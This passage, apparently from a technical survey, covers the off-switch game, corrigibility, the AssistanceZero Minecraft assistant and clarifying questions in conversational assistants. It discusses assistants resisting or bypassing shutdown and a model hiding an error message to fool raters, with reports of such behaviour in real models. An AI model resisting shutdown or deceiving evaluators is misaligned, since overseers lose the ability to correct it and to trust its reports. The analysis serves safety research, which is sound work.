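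Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The second term is what the assistant would lose if people overruled it at random. The first term is what the assistant gains because people's decisions aren't random. This gain grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision follows the action's value.

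Rejecting a good action and approving a bad one can have very different effects. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that any belief the agent has about an action's value, and any pattern of mistakes by the person, can be reduced to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how reliably the person decides in each case. Waiting for the person to decide is better than acting if the losses the person would prevent exceed the gains they would block.

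For the action with a 0.95 probability of being good, acting without asking is worth 9. If the person catches only half of the bad actions but never blocks a good one, waiting for their decision is worth 9.25. If they catch every bad action but block 6 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 8.93. If they approve everything without reading it, waiting is worth exactly 9, so the assistant gains nothing by asking.

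Designers can't solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many possible actions.

### Deference that fades with learning

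The better an assistant knows what a person wants, the less reason it has to let them decide. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 that an action is good, then sees four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the action is good. The probability rises to 0.96. At the start, it would help to let a person who makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time overrule the assistant, but after the evidence it no longer helps, because the assistant has only a 4 per cent chance of being wrong if it acts.

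Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an assistant has learned everything it expects to learn, it may attribute any further objection to human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. An assistant with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources instead of waiting for the person to teach it, and then decide for itself.

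One reply is that a good assistant should ask less as it learns, since people don't want to confirm the same coffee order every morning. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot that has an accurate model of the person and acts on its average estimate of their goal does at least as well at every step as one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain from disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn their goal.

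In this ideal case, the robot does no harm by deferring less as it grows more confident, because it becomes confident only in the truth. The objection is much stronger if the robot can become confident in something false.

### Goals missing from the list

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's mistake has this effect. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ and tells the machine what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that the machine calculates the value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5 per cent of cases the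 sign is wrong and θ is 1, which reduces the average reward by 2.5. That is enough to make the average negative, however the person plays.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If the programmer has hard-coded the machine to obey the shutdown command, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the machine down if it disobeys. But the losses return if the machine can take a route on which no one can shut it down.

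Carey also tries giving the machine a bonus for accepting shutdown. If the bonus is large, the machine shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the bonus equals the reward it expects to miss by shutting down, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but not when avoiding it brings a small benefit.

A common reply to this kind of example is that the machine should consider a wider range of possible goals, and that would work here. If the faulty machine had also considered θ = −1, its formula would have allowed a value of −50, and the person's orders would have been strong evidence for that value.

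In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the person cared about was too disobedient, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included things the person didn't care about was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. It therefore seems safer to include too many possible goals than too few. However, the simulations were simple, with ten actions and ten features that added up to a reward.

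Designers can also try to detect gaps in the robot's model. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that picks the goal under which the person's orders so far would be most likely. This robot should nearly always obey the first order, so if it doesn't, something is probably missing from its model. They also propose a trial period in which the robot follows all orders and checks whether it could have predicted them. If it couldn't, it keeps obeying.

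Carey objects that a faulty robot can pass this test. Suppose it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial, then takes the bad action every time. No machine can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers have to use approximations, and any of these might contain an error that matters. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can verify separately, attached to a machine with no incentive to remove it. Widening the range of goals makes this kind of failure less likely, and the module would cover the cases nobody anticipated.

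### When each side knows something different

Even with a perfect model and a rational person, it can be best for the assistant not to ask. The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

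| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. They refuse if they are on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if they are on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then earns 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking, because that code can do little harm, and asks only about the version 2.0 code. This earns 7/4 on average, the most they can achieve without talking to each other.

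If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can run it only when the versions match, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a player who knows everything the other knows can make the decision alone. So an assistant with no reason to withhold anything should explain its proposal as well as ask for approval.

Partial improvements in information have less predictable effects. Better information never lowers the best average reward the pair can achieve, but it can change who should decide. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant should defer less when the person knows more, and others in which it should defer less when it knows less itself. Limited communication can also reduce deference. A designer therefore can't assume that giving people more information will always make the assistant defer to them more often.

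### Hearing "no" and booking anyway

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) applies the game to an assistant, Rob, that is fairly sure its user, Alice, would like a certain hotel. Rob thinks every value of booking from −10 to 90 is equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always correct. If more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading, Rob should book without asking.

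This threshold is much lower than Rob's 10 per cent chance of being wrong because, in the formula above, a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while a good one gains 45. Alice might mislead Rob by mumbling, by saying what she thinks she ought to want, or by answering strategically. At any error rate above zero, Rob could be confident enough not to ask.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Rob can listen to Alice and then do what it likes, Good's theorem still holds, so listening can't make the decision worse on average. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would still value the booking at about 2.8 after hearing "no", and would go ahead. Deferring means giving up that freedom, and the theorem doesn't show that giving up options is worthwhile.

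Good's theorem may not apply to real machines. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a machine that followed one of them might avoid information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too slow for large problems, and a machine that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly can sometimes have good reason to refuse free information.

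Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that deference depends on how reliable people are. Neth shows with numbers how little unreliability it takes to remove that deference. The game was meant to make it safe for designers not to know the right reward function, but now they have to choose the right starting belief for the assistant, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A large possible loss gives even a confident assistant a reason to wait, but only if its starting belief allows that people might mind an orange sky.

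In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) find that small changes to the game can also lead an assistant to resist correction, whether the game is repeated, the person is irrational or feedback has a cost. They suggest treating openness to correction as a matter of degree, and think an assistant that is nearly open to correction might still avoid the worst outcomes.

### Assistants with no doubt at all

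In the original game, the assistant's belief is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the assistant has to learn it. The person sends the assistant a set of choices between pairs of options, and the assistant uses these choices to estimate how much the person values each option. It then decides whether to replace the person's current plan with a new one, keep the current plan or let the person decide.

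| | Assistant is certain | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never makes mistakes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | It depends on the amounts |

If an assistant is certain which plan is better, letting an error-prone person decide lowers the average result by its own estimate, because the person might choose the worse plan. If asking also has any drawback, such as delay, the assistant won't defer even to a person who never makes mistakes.

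Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people, each with 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of a person's values never deferred. Three others, which tracked their uncertainty using different approximations, all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions to one another. The first result follows from the proof, so the simulation illustrates it rather than testing it. The similarity among the other three is more useful to designers because it suggests that even a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none.

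### Options that people can't rank

Some choices look like mistakes but aren't. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider people who care about several things and have no fixed way to trade them off. They call such preferences *incomplete* because some pairs of options have no ranking.

Suppose someone judges holidays by comfort and adventure. A hotel scores 10 for comfort and 2 for adventure, and a trek scores 4 and 9. If the person puts a weight of $w$ on comfort and $1-w$ on adventure, the hotel is better when $w$ is above 7/13, or about 0.54. If $w$ varies a little around that value, they will choose the hotel on some days and the trek on others. An assistant that assumes a single scale of value will interpret this variation as a high error rate. If it is also certain of that scale, it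 will stop letting the person choose.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank two options. The assistant then learns a separate score for each value and treats one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. With this change, deferring to a rational person is never the worse choice. They argue that the usual way of training language models on human preferences is "flawed from the start", because it generally makes people pick one of two answers.

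That criticism seems too strong when applied to deference. An assistant that remains uncertain can treat the changing choices as noise and still have reason to ask. But it may draw the wrong conclusion from them, which is the better argument for recording "I can't choose". A drawback of the proposal is that when no option is best on every score, the assistant can't decide and has to leave the choice to the person.

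### Putting the shutdown command first

Incomplete preferences don't solve the problem of an assistant that values its task more than obeying a command to stop. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

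Rewarding the assistant for obeying the person about shutdown fails if it can gain more by disobeying. Suppose obeying is worth 100 points and each task is worth up to 10. The assistant will stop rather than finish one task, but it will ignore a shutdown command if it can finish eleven tasks worth 10 points each. Making the reward infinite doesn't help, because every obedient plan then has infinite value and the assistant can't tell a good one from a bad one.

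Benavoli and colleagues recommend a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The assistant first compares plans by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and compares their task value only if they tie, so no amount of task value can outweigh the instruction. Mathematicians call such values "non-Archimedean". If the person hasn't asked for a shutdown, staying on counts as compliance, so the assistant has no reason to switch itself off.

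They would build this order in rather than have the assistant learn it. If the training data doesn't record whether people had asked for a shutdown when they made their choices, the assistant will learn only whether people usually prefer it on or off.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly ranks five values. Deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact all count for more than the task. Because the task reward has an upper limit, finite gaps between their weights can be enough to maintain the ranking.

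Strict priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an assistant that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to a café, because any drive could kill someone. They consider shutdown easier because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. But almost any task could slightly change the chance that a later shutdown command gets through. An assistant that gave absolute priority to keeping that chance high might do little except keep its off switch working. Their model doesn't include this uncertainty, and they leave open how to build strict priorities into a real system.

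### When to propose and when to proceed

Most of an assistant's decisions have nothing to do with shutdown, but the same calculation applies to them. In LookOut, the value of asking was a number that somebody had to enter. The off-switch game derives it from what the person would do with the question. If $c$ is the cost of interrupting them, a proposal is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L - c$$

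Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure about each of three tasks, the person gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, and an interruption reduces the payoff by 0.2. The values below are illustrative.

| Task | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Proceed | Propose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Proceed |
| Book a hotel room | 10 | 20 | 8.50 | 8.78 | Propose |
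| Pay an unusual invoice | 1 | 100 | −4.05 | 0.45 | Propose |

The assistant is equally confident about all three, but the best choice also depends on the stakes, as with LookOut. If the person is in a hurry and gets 15 per cent of answers wrong, proposing the room is worth 7.73 and proposing the invoice is worth −0.14. The assistant should then book the room without asking and leave the invoice until the person has time to look at it properly.

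Answers also help with later decisions. If the assistant expects to face the same choice many times, asking early is worth more than the formula implies, and asking again is worth less. But which newsletters someone reads is little evidence of which invoices they would pay, so an assistant that has stopped asking about one kind of task may still need to ask about another.

An assistant can also proceed without asking and still let the person stop it, whereas proceeding in the original game prevents the person from stopping it. For example, an assistant that archives a newsletter without asking can leave an undo button and obey if someone tells it to stop. Asking takes up the person's attention every time, while a working stop button takes up almost none until they need it. An unprompted "stop" is probably also better evidence of what the person wants than a quick click on a routine approval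 request, because the person has noticed something and decided to step in.

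## A Minecraft building assistant: solving a large assistance game

An assistant can consider every possible goal when there are only two shapes or 226 folders to choose from, but not when the goal is a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a small Minecraft world with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. A neural network uses the person's actions so far to guess which house they want, and the assistant uses those guesses to plan its own actions. The researchers hope the same approach could replace part of how companies train chatbots.

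### A house only the person can see

The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten types of block, including air. At every step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The person can see a blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the world and the person's actions. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant on some of these houses and tested it on others.

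Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the edit distance between the world $s$ and the house $\theta$, which is the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn one into the other. If the players' actions change the world from $s$ to $s'$, both players receive

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

A correct change earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, just as the pie-baking robot could make a crust before it knew the filling. The final decorations require knowing much more about the house.

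### How an assistant learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The assistant plays many games with a simulated person, and after each batch of games, PPO raises the probability of the actions that led to higher rewards. On average, the trained assistant built 0 per cent of the house.

Suppose one in ten of the blocks the assistant places early in training is correct. Placing a block then earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, while standing still earns 0. The assistant therefore learns to stop building long before it learns which blocks are correct, and then it gets few chances to find out.

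The reward is also very noisy. Both players receive points for the person's blocks, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, rewards count for roughly the next 20 steps, so the effect of a single good block is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else both players do in that time. A sensible guess about the house will also sometimes lose a point.

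It helped a little to reward the assistant only for its own blocks and to add a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With both changes, and without the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant built 7 per cent of the house. But rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks means the two players no longer share a reward. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

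They also had the PPO network predict the house as an extra task. None of the versions that did this built more than 3 per cent of the house, so a prediction was little use unless the assistant could plan with it.

### One network with four outputs

AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search simulates sequences of moves. This works because AlphaZero is programmed with the rules of the game and can use them to determine who has won. A building assistant can't look ahead in the same way, since what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on the house the person wants, which the assistant can't see.

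AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero by learning to predict both. Its network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- the value of the situation, meaning the total reward it expects from now on
- the goal, as a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person could take next

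The goal output consists of 11,000 numbers (1,100 locations times ten types), far fewer than the $10^{400}$ possible houses. It loses some information, such as that the roof is either all wood or all stone. But an action changes only one location, so the output is enough to estimate the action's immediate reward. If an empty location has a 0.7 probability of being stone in the finished house and a 0.3 probability of staying empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, placing stone would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant should leave the location empty.

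### Searching through possible futures

Before each action in training, the assistant simulates 100 possible futures, each of which goes as follows:

1. The search picks the assistant action with the highest score, using the formula below.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out what the world would look like.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal output.
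4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't seen before. The network estimates the value of that situation, and the search uses this to update its estimates for every action that led there.

The score of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that tried the action, $\pi$ is the probability from the network's action output, $N$ counts how many times the search has tried each action, and $c$ is a constant. The second part raises the scores of actions that have a high $\pi$ but that the search has rarely tried. Suppose $c$ is 1, and the search has tried placing a block nine times ($Q = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.6$) and waiting once ($Q = 0.3$, $\pi = 0.4$). Placing scores 0.69 and waiting scores 0.93, so the next simulation tries waiting. When the search ends, the assistant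 favours the actions that the search tried most often.

The network predicts the house again after each simulated step, so the search accounts for what the assistant could learn from the person's next move. QMDP, the shortcut that left the robot waiting in the pie example, would instead assume that the assistant was about to learn exactly which house the person wants.

The search estimates the reward for the person's block with the updated prediction, because where they build is evidence about the house. It uses the earlier prediction for the assistant's own block, because the assistant should learn nothing about the goal from its own actions. The same was true of the robot arm that shared control with a person using a joystick.

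### What the network learns from

Training adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the loss. For a game of $n$ steps, it is

$$\begin{aligned} L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\,&\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2\big(\hat V(h_t)-G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \\ &+ \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H_t \mid h_t)\Big] \end{aligned}$$

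$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The λs are weights. In order, the five terms do the following:

- The action term (weight 1) moves the network's suggestions towards the choices the search made, so the network gradually learns to choose well without searching.
- The value term (weight 0.01) compares the predicted value $\hat V$ with $G_t$, the discounted reward the players went on to earn.
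- The goal term (weight 3) penalises the network for giving the true house a low probability.
- The stability term (weight rising from 0 to 30) penalises the network for moving away from $\hat p_t$, the prediction it made when the game took place. Without this term, the goal output tends to fit the most recent houses too closely.
- The last term (weight 1) penalises the network for giving a low probability to what the person actually did.

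The goal term trains the network to estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. If a location should be stone, the penalty is 0.36 when the network had given stone a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 when it had given 0.1. Over many games, the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each type of block is right after a given history, and those frequencies are the Bayes' rule probabilities. Nobody has to list the houses or write a formula for how people build. However, this works only because the training program picks the house and can look up the right answer, which it can't do for a real user's wishes.

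### A quarter of the house

After about 8 million steps of training, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,000 games with houses it had never seen.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
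| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The person placed or broke 21 per cent fewer blocks, and the pair finished more of the house. Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so the network had already learned enough from searching to do as well without it. In a smaller test, a version that couldn't remember earlier steps built nothing useful. Removing the stability term cut the assistant's share from 25 to 18 per cent, although each figure had a margin of about 5 points.

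AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Ananthakrishnan, Russell and colleagues describe it as performing well in practice, but their own guarantees apply to much simpler repeated games.

### Eight models of a person

The assistant's training partner has to behave like a real person, or the assistant may not learn to help real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and used the recordings to compare eight human models. Two models learned only to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate the recordings, one from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three used piKL, which starts from one of the imitation models and adds a search for rewarding actions.

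The table below includes the two reward-based models and, for the other two types, the versions that learned from all the recordings. The second column gives the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model assigned to what a real player building alone did next.

| Human model | Probability of the real action | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
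| PPO | 1 in 200,000 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 14% | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Assistance games usually assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational. The PPO model approximates such a person, and it was by far the worst predictor. People building a house apparently deviate from optimal behavior in ways that random mistakes don't capture.

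The pure imitation model predicted the next action best but built too slowly. Each small error puts it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Adding planning steers the model back towards the blueprint, while imitation keeps its actions similar to a person's. The combined model closely matches human building speed partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the balance between reward and imitation to achieve this.

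They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants and the purely reward-based ones the worst. The model that predicts behaviour best doesn't necessarily lead to the best help, as Milli and Dragan had found with people teaching robots. With the chosen piKL model, the final assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179.

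### Sixteen people, five houses each

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of 16 participants a house from the test set to build, shown as a transparent blueprint over the game. Each participant built the house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint. Participants didn't know which helper they had.

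On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant an average helpfulness rating of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for these averages are plus or minus 0.3 to 0.5 points. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the others. Nobody had programmed it to do this. Presumably the network had learned from the training houses that if one block at the top of a wall is wrong, its neighbours usually are too.

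The imitation-trained assistant was a weak competitor. Laidlaw and colleagues designed its training to resemble the early stages of training a language model. It first learned to predict players' actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, then learned to imitate the human helper in recorded games. Only nine recorded games included a helper, so it had little help to copy, and trying 540 combinations of training settings didn't make up for that.

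The study also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Laidlaw and colleagues most want to replace. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The researchers argue that RLHF would be hard to use in Minecraft, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody can say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but the experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

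Minecraft is also an unusually easy place to help someone. The participants had an exact goal that never changed, whereas people who ask for help with an essay may have only a vague idea of what they want. A wrong block was easy to remove, and the assistant began with good information about what the houses would be like.

### A chatbot as a building assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless propose training language models in the same way.

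| Part of the game | Minecraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Moving, placing and breaking blocks | Messages |
| State | The world | The conversation so far |
| Hidden goal | A house | A written description of a task |
| Human model | Imitation with planning | A language model playing somebody with that task, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward | Getting closer to the house | A verdict from another language model, which knows the task |

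For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask a question early, whereas RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time.

The main safety argument is about deception, since a model trained to please human raters can gain by fooling them. Suppose a chatbot is asked to fix a bug. An honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while hiding the error message convinces 90 per cent of raters that the bug is gone. RLHF would favour hiding the message. If the reward instead depends on tests the model can't see, hiding the message gets no reward, even if it pleases the simulated user.

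The argument is weaker when the judge is a language model. In this example, hiding the error message again earns the assistant more reward on average if it fools the judge more than 60 per cent of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception", since the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would be given the task. The judge would have better information than a rater who has to guess whether the work is good, which should help, but training would still reward any trick that works on the judge.

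### What the trained program actually does

Rohin Shah, who led the study with the pie-baking robot, thinks highly of assistance games but has a different doubt about using them with deep learning. Training amounts to a search for a program that scores well, and the resulting program is what acts intelligently. For the game to make that program safe, the program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs could behave identically on those inputs, and only some would reason like the assistant in the game.

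For instance, a chatbot might learn to ask one question and then start work because that suits most simulated users. On the training tasks, it could behave just like a chatbot that takes its uncertainty into account. The difference would appear only when a real user made an unusual request that called for more than one question.

AssistanceZero partly answers this objection, because anyone can inspect its goal output and the search explicitly uses it. But the assistant did just as well in simulation with the search turned off. It then acts on the network's suggestions alone, and nothing forces those suggestions to agree with its prediction of the house. The network also learned to make that prediction from houses, and it could be confidently wrong if somebody decided to build a ship. A chatbot trained as proposed wouldn't necessarily have a separate goal output to inspect. Shah adds that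 trying to solve this problem leads back to many of the questions that other alignment researchers already study.

### Practising on simulated users

Several groups have trained language models in games much like the proposed one. *CollabLLM* (2025), which appeared slightly before AssistanceZero, rewards a model's reply according to how well a simulated conversation goes afterwards. In a study of 201 people writing documents, it increased their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent compared with models trained in the usual way.

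Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, came closer to the full proposal. They extracted users' aims from real chats and gave each aim to a simulated user. The assistant saw only the conversation, which lasted up to five turns. Two language models that knew the aim scored the result. Only the simulated user changed between experiments. One version was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots.

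In writing tasks, 283 people compared two assistants' replies side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58 per cent of the time over the original and 57 per cent of the time over the one trained with the role-playing user. It is unclear why training with a simulated user helped so much more in *CollabLLM*, though the two studies rewarded their assistants differently.

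Using a larger language model for the role-playing made no significant difference to the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. It seems a more capable model doesn't automatically behave more like a person. This matches the Minecraft experiments, where the best assistants came from human models that had learned from recordings of people.

The study also illustrates Shah's point about training inputs. When Suh and colleagues tested both assistants with the role-playing user, the judges scored them almost equally (88.5 and 88.7 out of 100). With the fine-tuned user, which was vaguer and held back information, the assistant that had practised with role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Testing only with the role-playing user would have missed this difference. Realistic practice clearly helps, but the scores don't measure how an assistant arrives at its replies, and the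 experiment didn't test whether training made it less deceptive.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) improves the simulated user in another way, by training it to evaluate each turn of the conversation. An assistant trained with these simulated users met more checklist requirements than assistants trained with ordinary simulators. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines the conversation as an assistance game and simulates how users with different aims would respond.

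All these simulated users start with something definite in mind. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) argues that real people often haven't formed an intention yet, so no question could reveal it. Someone writing a birthday speech may find out what they want to say only after reading two bad drafts. In an assistance game, $\theta$ exists from the start, so helping someone work out what they want would require a goal that develops during the conversation.

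Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI models, has tried training assistants on data from real users instead. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source version of the Minecraft assistant that retrains on recordings of its user's games. *Introducing CodeAssist* applies the idea to programming exercises. A fixed language model writes the code, and a small model learns when and how to step in, based on which lines the user keeps, corrects or deletes.

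Gensyn argues that this avoids the potentially deceptive feedback found in RLHF. But keeping a line is also a form of approval, so if a user overlooks a bug and keeps the faulty line, the assistant will learn that the line was helpful. The company gives no results for either prototype, so it is too early to say how well they work.

### Russell on perfect alignment

In early October 2026, OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, Russell regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People took it to mean building machines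 that know exactly what we want and match our wishes perfectly, which Russell considers unattainable.

Despite the headline, Russell has not abandoned assistance games. They have always been based on the premise that nobody can write down a complete goal for a machine in advance, and he was still publishing on them in July 2026, with Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. He wants governments to require certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft. Certification would catch some failures that training misses, but inspectors would also see only how a model behaves in the situations they test.

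## Language assistants: asking a question or acting

The Minecraft assistant could learn about the house only by watching the person build. A language assistant can also ask questions, and because it can ask about almost anything, it has to work out which ones are worth the person's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, presents REVOIR, a method for making this decision at every turn of a conversation. REVOIR requires no training because it prompts an existing language model to guess what the user meant, predict their replies and compare the likely results.

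### A conversation as an assistance game

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define a *conversational assistance game*, in which the state consists of the outside world (a kitchen, say, or a program's code) and the conversation so far. The user starts with a request, and the players then take turns. The assistant can ask a question, give an answer or act on the world. The user can reply, correct the assistant or end the conversation. The hidden goal θ is a description, in ordinary language, of what the user meant. Both players receive

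$$R = G(s,\theta) - C(a^H, a^A)$$

$G$ measures how well the final result suits the user and counts only when the conversation ends. $C$ is the burden on the user of reading questions, typing replies and putting up with wrong actions.

Earlier work on clarifying questions usually assumed that the conversation ended when the assistant answered. In this game, the user may be able to correct a bad answer, so the assistant can also learn by acting and then being corrected.

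### What REVOIR works out at each turn

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, and there were television versions as well. REVOIR takes these steps:

1. The language model lists five things the user might have meant and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.
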